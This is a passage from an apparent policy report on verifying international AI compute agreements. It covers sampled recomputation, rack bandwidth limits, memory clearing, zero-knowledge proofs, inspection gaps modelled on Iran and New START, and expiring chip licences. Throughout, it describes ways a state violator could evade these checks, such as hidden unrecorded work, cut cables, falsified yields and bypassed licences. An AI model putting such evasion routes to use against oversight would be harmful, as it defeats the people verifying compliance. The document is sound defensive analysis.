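According to Cankaya, after 3,000 checks with no false records, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of all records are false. This holds for a data centre of any size, so the verifier doesn't need more checks to maintain the same percentage limit as data centres grow. However, 0.1 per cent of a data centre ten times as large is ten times as much computation. If the agreement bans training runs of a fixed size, the verifier has to do more checks as data centres grow, or accept that more illegal work could go undetected.

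These calculations assume that all work leaves a record, and that repeating the work described in a false record always exposes it. Chips that generate text often use less than half of their arithmetic capacity, so they have room for unrecorded work. Cankaya suggests comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done, but the research on how to do this was unpublished when the draft was written.

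### Limits on data flow between racks

Racks used to train a model together must keep exchanging updates to it, while racks used to answer questions mostly send and receive text. A verifier could therefore hinder joint training by removing the fast network between racks and limiting the speed of the remaining connections.

An informal assessment of Plan A from 2026, which its author describes as non-expert notes, considers a limit of 10 megabytes (MB) per second for each rack. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, sending a full update takes

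10^12 bytes ÷ 10^7 bytes per second = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Ordinary training would need such an exchange every few seconds. Answering questions might take only a few MB per second per rack, although the author got this estimate from ChatGPT.

The limit would slow training by much less than these figures suggest, because the methods for training across distant sites also work between racks. The assessment puts the slowdown at roughly ten times, a figure extrapolated from a model with 72 billion parameters. At that rate, if all the declared chips in Plan A were training illegally, they would do about as much training as 10 per cent of the world's chips working normally, far more than the hidden 1.5 per cent could. The real slowdown might be larger, because the 72-billion-parameter run used only 20 copies of the model and a large data centre would need thousands.

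A limit on link speed reveals almost nothing about the owner's work. Its main drawbacks are that the owner must rewrite the software that serves customers and give up other work that needs fast links, such as large scientific simulations. Ansari considers limits imposed by outside equipment a near-term prospect and limits built into chips speculative.

Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would stop large training runs without blocking legitimate work. Ansari mentions an idea from a BIS request for comment to limit chips' communication outside an authorised group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At 1 gigabyte per second, the 28-hour update would take about 17 minutes.

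O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such a group needs a secure way to replace broken chips. They also warn that tampering with only a few chips might be enough for an owner to connect groups that are supposed to be separate.

### Clearing memory

Even with a speed limit, a rack could build up changes to a model over several weeks. The verifier could prevent this by regularly clearing the rack's memory and letting it reload only approved models.

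To confirm that the memory is clear, the verifier fills it with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. If the owner had kept anything else in memory, there wouldn't have been room for all the random data, and the rack couldn't return some of the pieces in time. The verifier learns nothing about the owner's models.

Clearing a rack takes up working time. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, it took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes uncleared. A rack limited to 10 MB per second can send a full trillion-parameter update in a little over a day, so the verifier would want to clear it at least daily, which would leave no time for work if each clearing took 24 hours.

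Solid-state drives cause most of the delay. In reply to the assessment, a contributor to Plan A's verification proposal said that owners could keep these drives outside the racks, which might cut the time needed to clear a rack to about 43 minutes. Clearing a rack once a day would then take 3 per cent of its time. Cankaya similarly estimates tens of minutes for fast memory and hours for drives. Engineers still have to show that this works on a full rack whose owner is trying to cheat.

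### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An owner could use one to prove that an approved model produced a recorded answer without giving the model or the customer's question to any computer the verifier trusts. Such proofs could therefore replace recomputation and put secrets at much less risk.

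The verifier needs proofs only for a sample, which weakens the usual objection that they take too much computing power. In small experiments for the Plan A assessment, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. At about that rate, an owner could prove one fragment in a billion by setting aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power.

The assessment concluded that about a billion false fragments might then get through, carrying a few gigabytes of hidden data. Its author later corrected this to tens of terabytes in the comments, because each false step can pass on much more data than the fragment itself. Ten terabytes is enough for ten full updates of a trillion-parameter model. Another commenter had heard from specialists that the proofs would take roughly 10,000 times more computation still, because each has to cover all the preceding text. The author doubts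 that this is necessary.

Cankaya starts from a published system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 fragments of text. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. With 17 billion requests a day, nearly five million could still be violations. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects the same assurance to require 1,000 chips, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet, although no one has tested the system on such a large model.

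Current zero-knowledge proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, so their results can differ slightly from those of AI chips, and most reveal the general design of the model. A bug in the proof software could let an owner prove a false claim. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice that could replace the isolated computers once the technology matures.

### When permitted work starts to look like training

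A rule that allows inference but forbids training works only if inspectors can tell the two apart, which is becoming harder. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the developer uses the best ones to improve it. A declared data centre could produce the answers, which is inference and can take most of the computing power, while a much smaller hidden one updated the model. Recomputation would correctly confirm that an approved model had produced every answer, but it would not reveal the training.

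To catch this, the verifier would have to judge what the answers were for. Cankaya's isolated computers could run AI to screen the content. But screening takes more judgement than checking a model against a list, and the software would have to withstand attempts to fool it.

Ansari expects classifiers that recognise training from power use and network traffic to become less reliable as training and inference become more alike. Models can also become more capable without further training by doing more computation on each answer. The systems that a training limit was meant to restrain could therefore keep improving even if a verifier enforced the limit perfectly.

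Video needs far more bandwidth than text. A rack sending 1,000 video streams at 5 megabits per second each would need a limit of at least 625 MB per second, and at that rate the trillion-parameter update would take 27 minutes instead of 28 hours. AI agents that watch a screen to operate a computer also need incoming video, and a generous limit on incoming data would make it easier to load a forbidden update into the rack. If outgoing data rose twentyfold, Cankaya and colleagues' storage cost would also rise, from €22.5 million to about €450 million, unless the owner could regenerate the data when asked.

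An agreement that permits some training, as MIRI's draft treaty does, is harder to verify from the start. Training needs the racks' fast network, so the verifier can't remove it. According to Cankaya, the taps would have to either record the traffic on these much faster links or surround all the chips used in a run. Engineers are still testing whether simple optical splitters work at such speeds.

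One advantage of traffic records as workloads change is that the verifier can re-examine old records with better software for as long as the owner has to keep them. A violator therefore has to evade future checks as well as current ones.

### Possible within a few years, but not ready now

Harack finds that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules about data centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked. Harack deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across small sites.

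Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms is less encouraging. The ones most needed for treaties are also the least mature.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection, cloud providers' records, rough power monitoring |
| Near-term | Chip registers, location checks by software, network limits outside the chip |
| Needs research and development | Counting FLOP on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches in chips |
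| Speculative | Training that starts only with several governments' cryptographic approval, network limits inside the chip |

The two findings are compatible because Ansari rates what exists now and Harack asks what a large effort could achieve. The timetables are harder to reconcile. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated, and governments may find it harder to make every manufacturer take part.

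Adding equipment to existing data centres could avoid much of this delay, since nobody would have to wait for new chips to replace old ones. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months, but that timetable is a design requirement rather than a forecast, and nobody has finished developing the equipment. Ansari's 20 mechanisms don't include network taps or memory clearing, so the low ratings for on-chip methods are weak evidence about these alternatives.

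The most useful evidence would come from building a small version. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration could start with one server answering requests, one recording device and one server checking the results. It could show whether the records match and how many false alarms occur. Protecting a whole data centre against a hostile government would be much harder, particularly because the owner could practise attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment.

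## When access or reporting stops

Inspectors, cameras and network taps work only while the monitored government allows them to. If it blocks them for six months and then restores access, they show what is in the data centre from that day on, but not what happened during those six months.

Nuclear inspectors call this a loss of continuity of knowledge. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken, authentic record that nobody has moved, altered or replaced the counted items since the last check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) maintains it largely with cameras and seals. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes an "active" seal as having a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of, for example, optical fibre and logs every opening. While the record is intact, inspectors have less need to measure the items again.

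A baseline is a count on one day, and continuity of knowledge lets a verifier keep relying on that count. Suppose inspectors count 100,000 chips in January and install cameras that have a 90 per cent chance of catching a removal. If the cameras are off from March to August, neither the January count nor the cameras, which work as before from September, would reveal that chips left in April and came back in July.

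A gap in monitoring matters more when evidence of a violation disappears quickly. When the IAEA estimates the chance of detecting an event, it considers how often inspectors look and how long traces last. A data centre built during a gap will still be there afterwards, but a training run may leave only a file. In six months, 100,000 H100e could complete six training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and even a perfect count of the chips afterwards would not reveal any of them.

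### The most that a gap can hide

A verifier can't know what happened during a gap, but it can work out a maximum:

possible hidden chips after the gap = possible hidden chips before it + the most the country could have made + the most it could have imported + declared chips that could have moved.

Suppose a country can make one million H100e a year, and the verifier's chip balance cannot rule out up to 50,000 hidden H100e. The government then blocks all monitoring for six months. The country's factories could make 500,000 H100e in that time, so up to 550,000 could be unaccounted for, even if foreign customs records rule out imports. If cameras were also off at declared sites with 200,000 H100e, the maximum would be 750,000.

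When inspectors return, they can recount the declared sites. If they find 190,000 of the 200,000 H100e, only 10,000 have moved, and the maximum falls to 560,000. The recount does not reduce the estimate of 500,000 that the factories could have made, because those chips would never have been on the inspectors' list.

This is a ceiling rather than an estimate, because the government could have reached it only by running its factories at full capacity and diverting every chip from its own companies. But a violator needs much less, since at one million H100e a year the factories would take just over five weeks to make the 100,000 needed for the 29-day run in the earlier example.

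Gaps also add more uncertainty as production grows. If output started at one million H100e a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, a six-month gap at the start would add about 630,000 H100e to the uncertainty. A gap of the same length starting a year later would add about 1.6 million.

### Iran

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran twice, for different items. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access, and closed them out of its workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Cameras in some places kept recording, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, including 27 cameras.

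The agency then reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It warned that a new baseline would take a long time to establish and would still be uncertain. But inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so they kept verifying the enriched uranium.

That ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for safety by the end of the month. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day of the first attack. This included 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that material, and the other 8 kg was an estimate from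 operating records and Iran's declarations.

Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo in September on steps towards resuming inspections. It let inspectors into undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power station and the Tehran research reactor, but not the bombed ones, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information. New American and Israeli attacks stopped inspections altogether on 28 February 2026. Inspectors returned in June and September to Bushehr, which has no enrichment plant.

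In its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, the agency repeats that it can't rule out that Iran has diverted declared nuclear material. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors can't establish where the 440.9 kg is, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Before June 2025, they inspected Iranian facilities almost daily.

None of this proves diversion. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the June 2025 attacks. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a year later that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan. But that impression can't replace the evidence an intact seal would provide.

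Satellite images supplied some of the missing information. In early 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. The agency therefore asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. On 29 March the agency saw severe damage at a heavy-water plant that Iran said had been attacked two days earlier. Planet was by then delaying its images of the region, so the agency presumably had another supplier or an exemption from the delay.

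Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges in 2021, which makes the gap since June 2025 harder to bound. To calculate how much uranium Iran could have enriched since then, the agency would need to know how many centrifuges Iran has. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it had planned to inspect on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The equivalent mistake for AI would be to lose track of the machines that make chips. If inspectors later couldn't count chips for a time, they would have no reliable production figure to put into the formula.

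Iran says it can't return to normal inspections while the United States threatens to attack the same facilities. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, which twice followed findings by the agency. The agency says Iran can't suspend its obligations under any circumstances. Whoever is right, a government that expects inspection data to help an enemy choose targets has a strong reason to withhold it, and the owner of a large data centre could have the same fear.

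### New START

Under New START, Washington and Moscow each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. They exchanged detailed data twice a year, notified each other when they moved or changed weapons, and carried out inspections. The monitoring ended in stages:

- In March 2020 the two sides paused inspections because of the pandemic.
- In August 2022 Russia declared its sites exempt from inspection.
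- In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty, stopping its data exchanges and notifications. It said it would still respect the limits.
- In March 2023 the United States withheld its own twice-yearly data in response, and in June it stopped most notifications.
- On 5 February 2026 the treaty expired.

The inspections mattered most for counting warheads. Until the suspension, Russia had to let American inspectors physically check the warheads on its deployed missiles, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), but no inspections had taken place since the pandemic began.

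Each side could still use satellites and other national technical means to watch silos, submarines and bomber bases. It could count most of the other's launchers and notice large construction projects. But the number of warheads on a missile can vary, and satellites can't see under the nose cone to count them. Analysts of data centres have a similar problem when they can see a building but not the chips inside.

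American confidence declined gradually. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Officials could no longer verify the total, but they could still estimate it because they had more than a decade of declarations and inspections to start from, and because changing the warheads on many missiles takes time.

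In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired. His offer didn't restore inspections, so each side would have to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to monitor the other. The treaty's ban on interfering with those satellites also expired.

A new AI agreement would have no such history. If monitoring stopped six months after the first inspection, the verifier would have one count, perhaps with large errors, and little idea of what normal activity looked like.

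### Reporting on AI

A government can also lose information about AI development in its own country by repealing a reporting duty. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

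These reports could have become part of a baseline. In September 2024 BIS proposed making companies report every quarter, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty ended because the policy changed, not because a company refused an inspector or broke a rule.

The reports already filed will have lost most of their value, since at the growth rate used earlier they would cover less than a fifth of the world's computing power by December 2026. The gap may be fairly easy to fill, because the companies presumably have invoices, power contracts and records of their training runs. A new law could require them to report on the missing period, but it would have to do so before they discarded the records.

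The duties now in force in Europe and California cover different things.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (revoked) | Training above 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster above about 100,000 H100s | Training plans, safety test results and security measures; each large cluster's location and size |
| EU AI Act (these duties in force since August 2025) | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; technical documents, including training compute, on request |
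| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety information; reports of serious incidents to the state |

Under the European deadline, a company with 100,000 H100e would have to notify the Commission by about day 17 of the 29-day run, because it would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day. It would have to notify sooner if it knew in advance that the run would pass the threshold. But the duty applies only to companies that offer models in Europe, and the Act exempts purely military uses, so a secret government project elsewhere would not have to report.

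Neither the European nor the Californian law requires companies to list their clusters. Both deal mainly with model safety, so they do little to help a verifier count chips or find undeclared ones. Even if a company obeyed both laws, a verifier might still not know how much compute it owned.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares AI reporting with the itemised lists of nuclear material that facilities give the IAEA. It proposes confidential reports listing the chips, servers and networking equipment in each data centre, but rates their feasibility as low because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. An international register would need such a body, but the American order shows that one government can demand similar but less detailed information from companies within its reach.

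She rates voluntary reporting higher because developers already publish documents about their models. But voluntary reporting is also the easiest to stop, and a company would probably stop when it had something to hide. Her most feasible suggestion is a public database of news, patents, research papers and shipping records. Maintaining it requires nobody's permission, so the work could continue after inspectors had left, but the database would contain less if companies stopped publishing.

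### Rebuilding a baseline

Inspectors' first job after a gap in monitoring is to stop it from growing. The IAEA can seal, or "freeze", unverified material until inspectors have time to measure it. Inspectors returning to a country's data centres could similarly seal the server halls and loading bays in a few days, then spend months counting the chips. Owners would want to keep their chips running, so the seals would have to go on doors and equipment racks rather than on power supplies.

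Inspectors can then check a random sample of the declared chips instead of every one. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of declared items, D is the smallest number of false or missing items that the inspectors want to catch, and β is the chance of missing them all. If an owner declares 100,000 chips and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 are missing or fake, they need to check 230. To notice 100, they need to check 2,277. This assumes that a check always recognises a fake, so inspectors would have to switch the chips on instead of just reading labels.

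An owner could still move chips between sites so that inspectors count them twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when it involves nuclear material, and counters it by inspecting several facilities at the same time. Chip serial numbers also help if the owner can't forge them.

Sampling rebuilds the list of declared chips. To learn how many undeclared chips there might be, the verifier has to work out how many chips the factories made during the gap. In the illustration, they could have made at most 500,000 H100e. If inspectors find 420,000 of these in declared data centres, with serial numbers that date them to the gap, at most 80,000 are missing. Production records might then show that the factories ran below capacity and made only 430,000, which would leave 10,000 missing.

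The factory could falsify those records. Some chips on every silicon wafer are defective, and the share that work, known as the yield, varies. If the factory made 500,000 working chips at a yield of 65 per cent but reported a yield of 60 per cent, it could hide about 38,000 of them among the supposed rejects. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a plant hides missing uranium within its normal measurement error. Chip inspectors could compare yields before and after the gap, but yields often improve as engineers gain experience, so a difference wouldn't prove much. Sales records from foreign memory suppliers would be harder for the factory to alter.

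The best evidence of how chips were used would be logs that continued during the gap. The recording devices would stay on site and store hashes of the data centre's traffic, and each new entry would include a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would change every later one. If the verifier had received the latest hash before the connection failed, the owner couldn't rewrite anything recorded up to that moment without being caught. For later entries, the verifier would have to trust the device's seal and secret key. Sending out a short hash each day, perhaps through a neutral country, would reduce this weakness with very little effort.

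Such logs do not need to be complete. Over six months, 100,000 H100e running continuously provide about 438 million chip-hours, and the forbidden 10^26 FLOP run needs about 69 million. If the logs reliably account for more than 84 per cent of the chip-hours, too few remain for the whole run. After a year-long gap, the logs would have to cover 92 per cent, and better training methods would raise both figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes the same kind of accounting for ordinary monitoring.

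The International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras in Iran continued recording after February 2021. The recordings could have let the agency reconstruct what it had missed, but Iran kept them and later removed the equipment. Local logs therefore protect well against a broken cable or a short diplomatic dispute, but much less well against a government that never intends to hand them over.

Interviews can cover periods with no records. Engineers may remember an unexplained shipment or colleagues who abruptly moved to another project. Baker and colleagues think the value of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without being noticed. They think the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Twenty trusted engineers might keep a project secret, but that is harder with a chip factory, which has to involve far more people.

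Verifiers should probably keep rewards for informants separate from inspections. In November 2026 the United States was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran objected that this could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi had to assure Iran that the inspectors would protect confidential information.

Even a careful reconstruction leaves some uncertainty about the gap. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge* treats confidence as depending on the time since the last measurement, the surveillance in between, the authenticity of the data and the known history of equipment failures. A new baseline should therefore have its own margin of error. If the old margin was 50,000 H100e and the inspectors can't account for another 10,000 from the gap, later counts should start with a margin of 60,000.

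### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of past activity by swiping surfaces with clean cloth and analysing the microscopic particles they pick up, which can reveal what kind of uranium was handled there. Other governments can also gather some evidence from outside the country. Since North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2009, they have relied on satellite images, seismic data and airborne traces such as xenon, according to Georgia Tech. AI chips give off no radiation, and a training run leaves no residue in the building, so if the owner erases the logs and the drives, a returning inspector may have nothing to test.

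AI verification would also be on a much larger scale. Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities, and Grossi has said its uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be enough for as many as ten bombs. There are more than 20 million AI chips, and owners regularly install, repair, sell and scrap them. A verifier that investigated every unexplained movement would never finish, so it would have to accept small losses that a nuclear inspector might not. However, chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas much nuclear material is gas or powder that inspectors have to weigh and analyse.

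Servers can be moved by lorry, but so can containers of enriched uranium, which is why the traffic at Isfahan worried the agency. The two cases differ more in what a violator ends up with. A country that secretly enriches uranium has to store it somewhere, and inspectors might find it years later. A trained model can fit on a few drives, and its owner can copy it to another country in hours. Recovering every hidden chip after a gap in monitoring wouldn't undo a training run that had already finished.

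A gap in chip records loses importance faster than a gap in nuclear records. Enriched uranium made in 2026 will be just as useful for a bomb in 2046, but few of today's chips will still be working by then. Until they fail, chips hidden during a gap could be used to exceed a fixed limit on training runs.

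## Designing a regime that survives the loss of a method

Inspections were the only reliable way to count Russia's deployed warheads and Iran's new centrifuges, so reliable counts ended when the inspectors lost access. The designers of an AI agreement could reduce this risk by using several methods for each verification task. They would also have to decide in advance what happens if all of those methods fail together.

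### Six layers and five losses

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could, if someone built it in full, check the whole agreement without the others:

1. Security features inside AI chips record what the chips compute.
2. Network taps record the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, and separate computers repeat samples of the declared work.
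4. Whistleblower programmes let staff report violations in confidence.
5. Verifiers interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations on their own.

The proposal treats satellite images and site inspections as supplements because a violator could evade them. But evading them can expose the violator to detection by one of the main verification layers. For example, a government that hides a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and someone there might reveal the project.

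A regime can also depend on every one of its parts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bases a "Compute Pause Button" on technical controls, tracing of chips and legal restrictions. It compares these to the legs of a tripod and warns that losing one could bring down the system. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all three lasting the year would be only 73 per cent.

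Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. The table shows how far this holds under five losses. Its entries are judgements, based mostly on Baker and colleagues' descriptions of the layers, and assume that each method worked before the loss. "Inspectors expelled" means that the host government also cuts off foreign monitoring equipment. "New domestic chips" come from a factory that the regime doesn't oversee.

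| Method | Images restricted | Inspectors expelled | Chip maker withdraws | New domestic chips | Chips' signing keys exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Works | Lost | Weaker | Misses them | Lost |
| Network taps | Works | Lost | Weaker | Misses them | Works |
| Sensors | Works | Lost | Works | Misses them | Works |
| Whistleblower programmes | Works | Weaker | Works | Weaker | Works |
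| Staff interviews | Works | Lost | Works | Weaker | Works |
| National intelligence | Weaker | Works | Works | Weaker | Works |
| Satellite images (supplement) | Lost | Works | Works | Weaker | Works |
| Site inspections (supplement) | Weaker | Lost | Works | Weaker | Weaker |

Expelling inspectors is the worst common-cause failure. It disables four of the six layers and weakens a fifth, whistleblower programmes, which work best when verifiers can meet staff regularly. The sixth, national intelligence, still works, but Harack warns that outside governments can't reliably learn in detail what a state's computers are doing.

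A new domestic chip factory could also make all three technical layers fail together, because they cover only chips that carry the monitoring features or sit beside the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues would deal with hidden chips by tracking every chip from the factory or by making chips that block forbidden work, but both remedies require someone to oversee the factory.

Stolen signing keys disable only one layer if the taps and sensors have their own keys. If one authority's key protects all three layers, a single theft could defeat them together, and the verifier might not notice because forged reports would look genuine. Using separate keys from separate issuers would be an inexpensive precaution.

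When a chip maker withdraws, the damage happens more slowly. The verifier loses software updates for the chip features, and it may be impossible to design taps for the next generation of chips without the maker's help.

Some shared weaknesses don't appear in the table. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers would affect both layers. A small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Teams that large would be hard to keep quiet, but Baker and colleagues expect them to shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

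The number of methods is therefore less important than who can stop them. A regime with taps, sensors and interviews has three methods, but the host government can stop all of them. Sales records from foreign memory makers might add more protection than a fourth device in the same building. Even so, any method that shows in detail what declared chips are computing needs the host's cooperation, so overlapping methods can't preserve that detail if the host expels inspectors.

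### When information stops arriving

A default rule sets out what happens when expected monitoring information doesn't arrive. Suppose the monitoring equipment at a declared data centre with 100,000 H100e stops reporting, and nobody outside knows why.

If the agreement has no rule for missing data, everyone will probably carry on as before. This takes the least effort, and it does no harm if a digger has cut a cable. But an owner who cut the cable deliberately can finish the forbidden 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days.

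The agreement could instead require an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its clusters. If the first three steps took ten days each, the run would be over before the verifier could demand a shutdown. The agreement would therefore need deadlines of a few days. It could also count a refused inspection as a violation, so that the owner couldn't gain by refusing.

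The regime could also lower the permitted compute while monitoring is down. If the limit fell by a quarter of its current level at the end of each week, the owner could do at most the equivalent of 28 days' work at full power, however long the outage lasted. That is just too little for the 29-day run. An honest owner would lose a quarter of its capacity in the second week and have a good reason to repair the equipment quickly. But the broken equipment is also what would show whether the owner had obeyed the limit. Thermal images might reveal a large drop in activity, but probably not a drop of a quarter.

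### Licences that lapse unless renewed

An expiring licence builds the reduction into the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. Once that work is done, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another key.

A licence has to expire before a violator can finish a forbidden training run. A one-week licence for 100,000 H100e would allow about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the forbidden run, but a three-month licence would allow enough for three such runs. Owners could also save up unused licences, unless the issuer refused to renew a chip's licence until the chip had used most of the last one.

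The argument for lapsing licences has five premises:

1. A verifier often can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate outage before the breakout time has passed.
2. If chips keep working during an outage, a violator can gain by causing one.
3. Governments may take too long to agree on a response.
4. If chips stop without a renewal, the outage hurts the owner, and nobody has to make a new decision.
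5. Engineers can make licences that owners can't easily remove or forge.

If all five are true, there is a strong case for giving large clusters licences that expire well within the breakout time. The first two fit the 29-day example. The third is plausible because the suspected violator may have a vote. The fourth applies only to chips that need a licence, so a hidden stock of older chips would keep running.

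The fifth premise is the least certain. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licences to existing chips by updating their built-in software. It estimates that this could take less than a year for chips that check that updates are genuine, block a return to older versions, and have secure permanent memory, all of which are fairly common features. Attackers could still get around the licensing, but they might need expensive equipment and find it difficult to repeat the attack on thousands of chips.

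That is less reassuring if the attacker is a government. Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. *5 plan a scenarios*, a discussion of alternatives to Plan A, also doubts that a licence would stop someone who physically possesses the chip.

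*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, with thousands of separate security blocks spread through each chip. Manufacturers would need years to design and deploy it. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes per renewal, which might worry owners who keep their data centres offline. If 100,000 chips renewed weekly, they would send out a gigabyte a week. A one-terabyte model would take about 19 years to leak through these messages, but a description of a new training method could leak in the first week.

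Under a licence system, a fault in the renewal service can shut down a data centre. If 100 data centres renewed weekly and one renewal in 1,000 failed, about five data centres a year would stop for no good reason. Chips whose licence wasn't renewed could slow to a tenth of their speed instead of stopping, which would stretch the 29-day run to 290 days. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest always allowing small clusters and some approved work, such as running models that regulators have found safe. They think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

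An issuer could coerce others by threatening to withhold renewals for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Sharing the power among several issuers, such as the United States, China and a neutral body, helps, but choosing how many of them must sign involves a trade-off.

| Signatures needed | Who could stop American chips | Who could keep a violator's chips running |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | All three issuers together | Any issuer, including the violator's own government |
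| Two of three | Any two issuers together | Any two issuers together |
| Three of three | Any single issuer | All three issuers together |

If one signature is enough to renew a chip's licence, neither large power can coerce the other, but either can license its own violations. If all three signatures are required, each can shut down the other's industry. Plan A would eventually give the United States and China this kind of mutual power, since either could halt the chips. The power may not stay mutual, because, as Aarne and Petrie warn, a government that had secretly freed its own chips from licensing could refuse to renew everyone else's licences.

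Baker and colleagues mention a milder option, in which the monitored government would issue its own licences from a few known chips and the verifier would watch all communication with those chips. This removes the verifier's power to coerce but also the automatic stop, because the government could keep issuing licences after it had stopped the verifier from watching.

Buyers who fear a shutdown may prefer chips without licences, which would create a motive to build them. American politics also makes licences difficult. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the bill doesn't require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch", so officials couldn't rely on that bill to make licences compulsory. Some buyers might accept licences anyway, because a licence could make it legal to export a chip to a customer who can't currently buy it.

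An agreement could require licences on both sides' chips, but a country with its own factories could resume making chips without licences. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react. But in the earlier example, a country's factories needed only about five weeks to make enough chips for the 29-day run.

Licences might also make cheating more attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's model, cheating pays if

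V × (1 − d) × w > 1,

where V is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't. They use 1.5 for V and 10 per cent for d, so cheating pays only if w is above 74 per cent. Suppose quick detection and an immediate response kept w at 60 per cent. The left side would be 0.81, and cheating wouldn't pay. If the cheater could bypass its licences while its rival remained bound by them, w might rise to 80 per cent and the left side to 1.08. These values are guesses. If a government valued winning twice as highly as the agreement, it would need only a 56 per cent chance.
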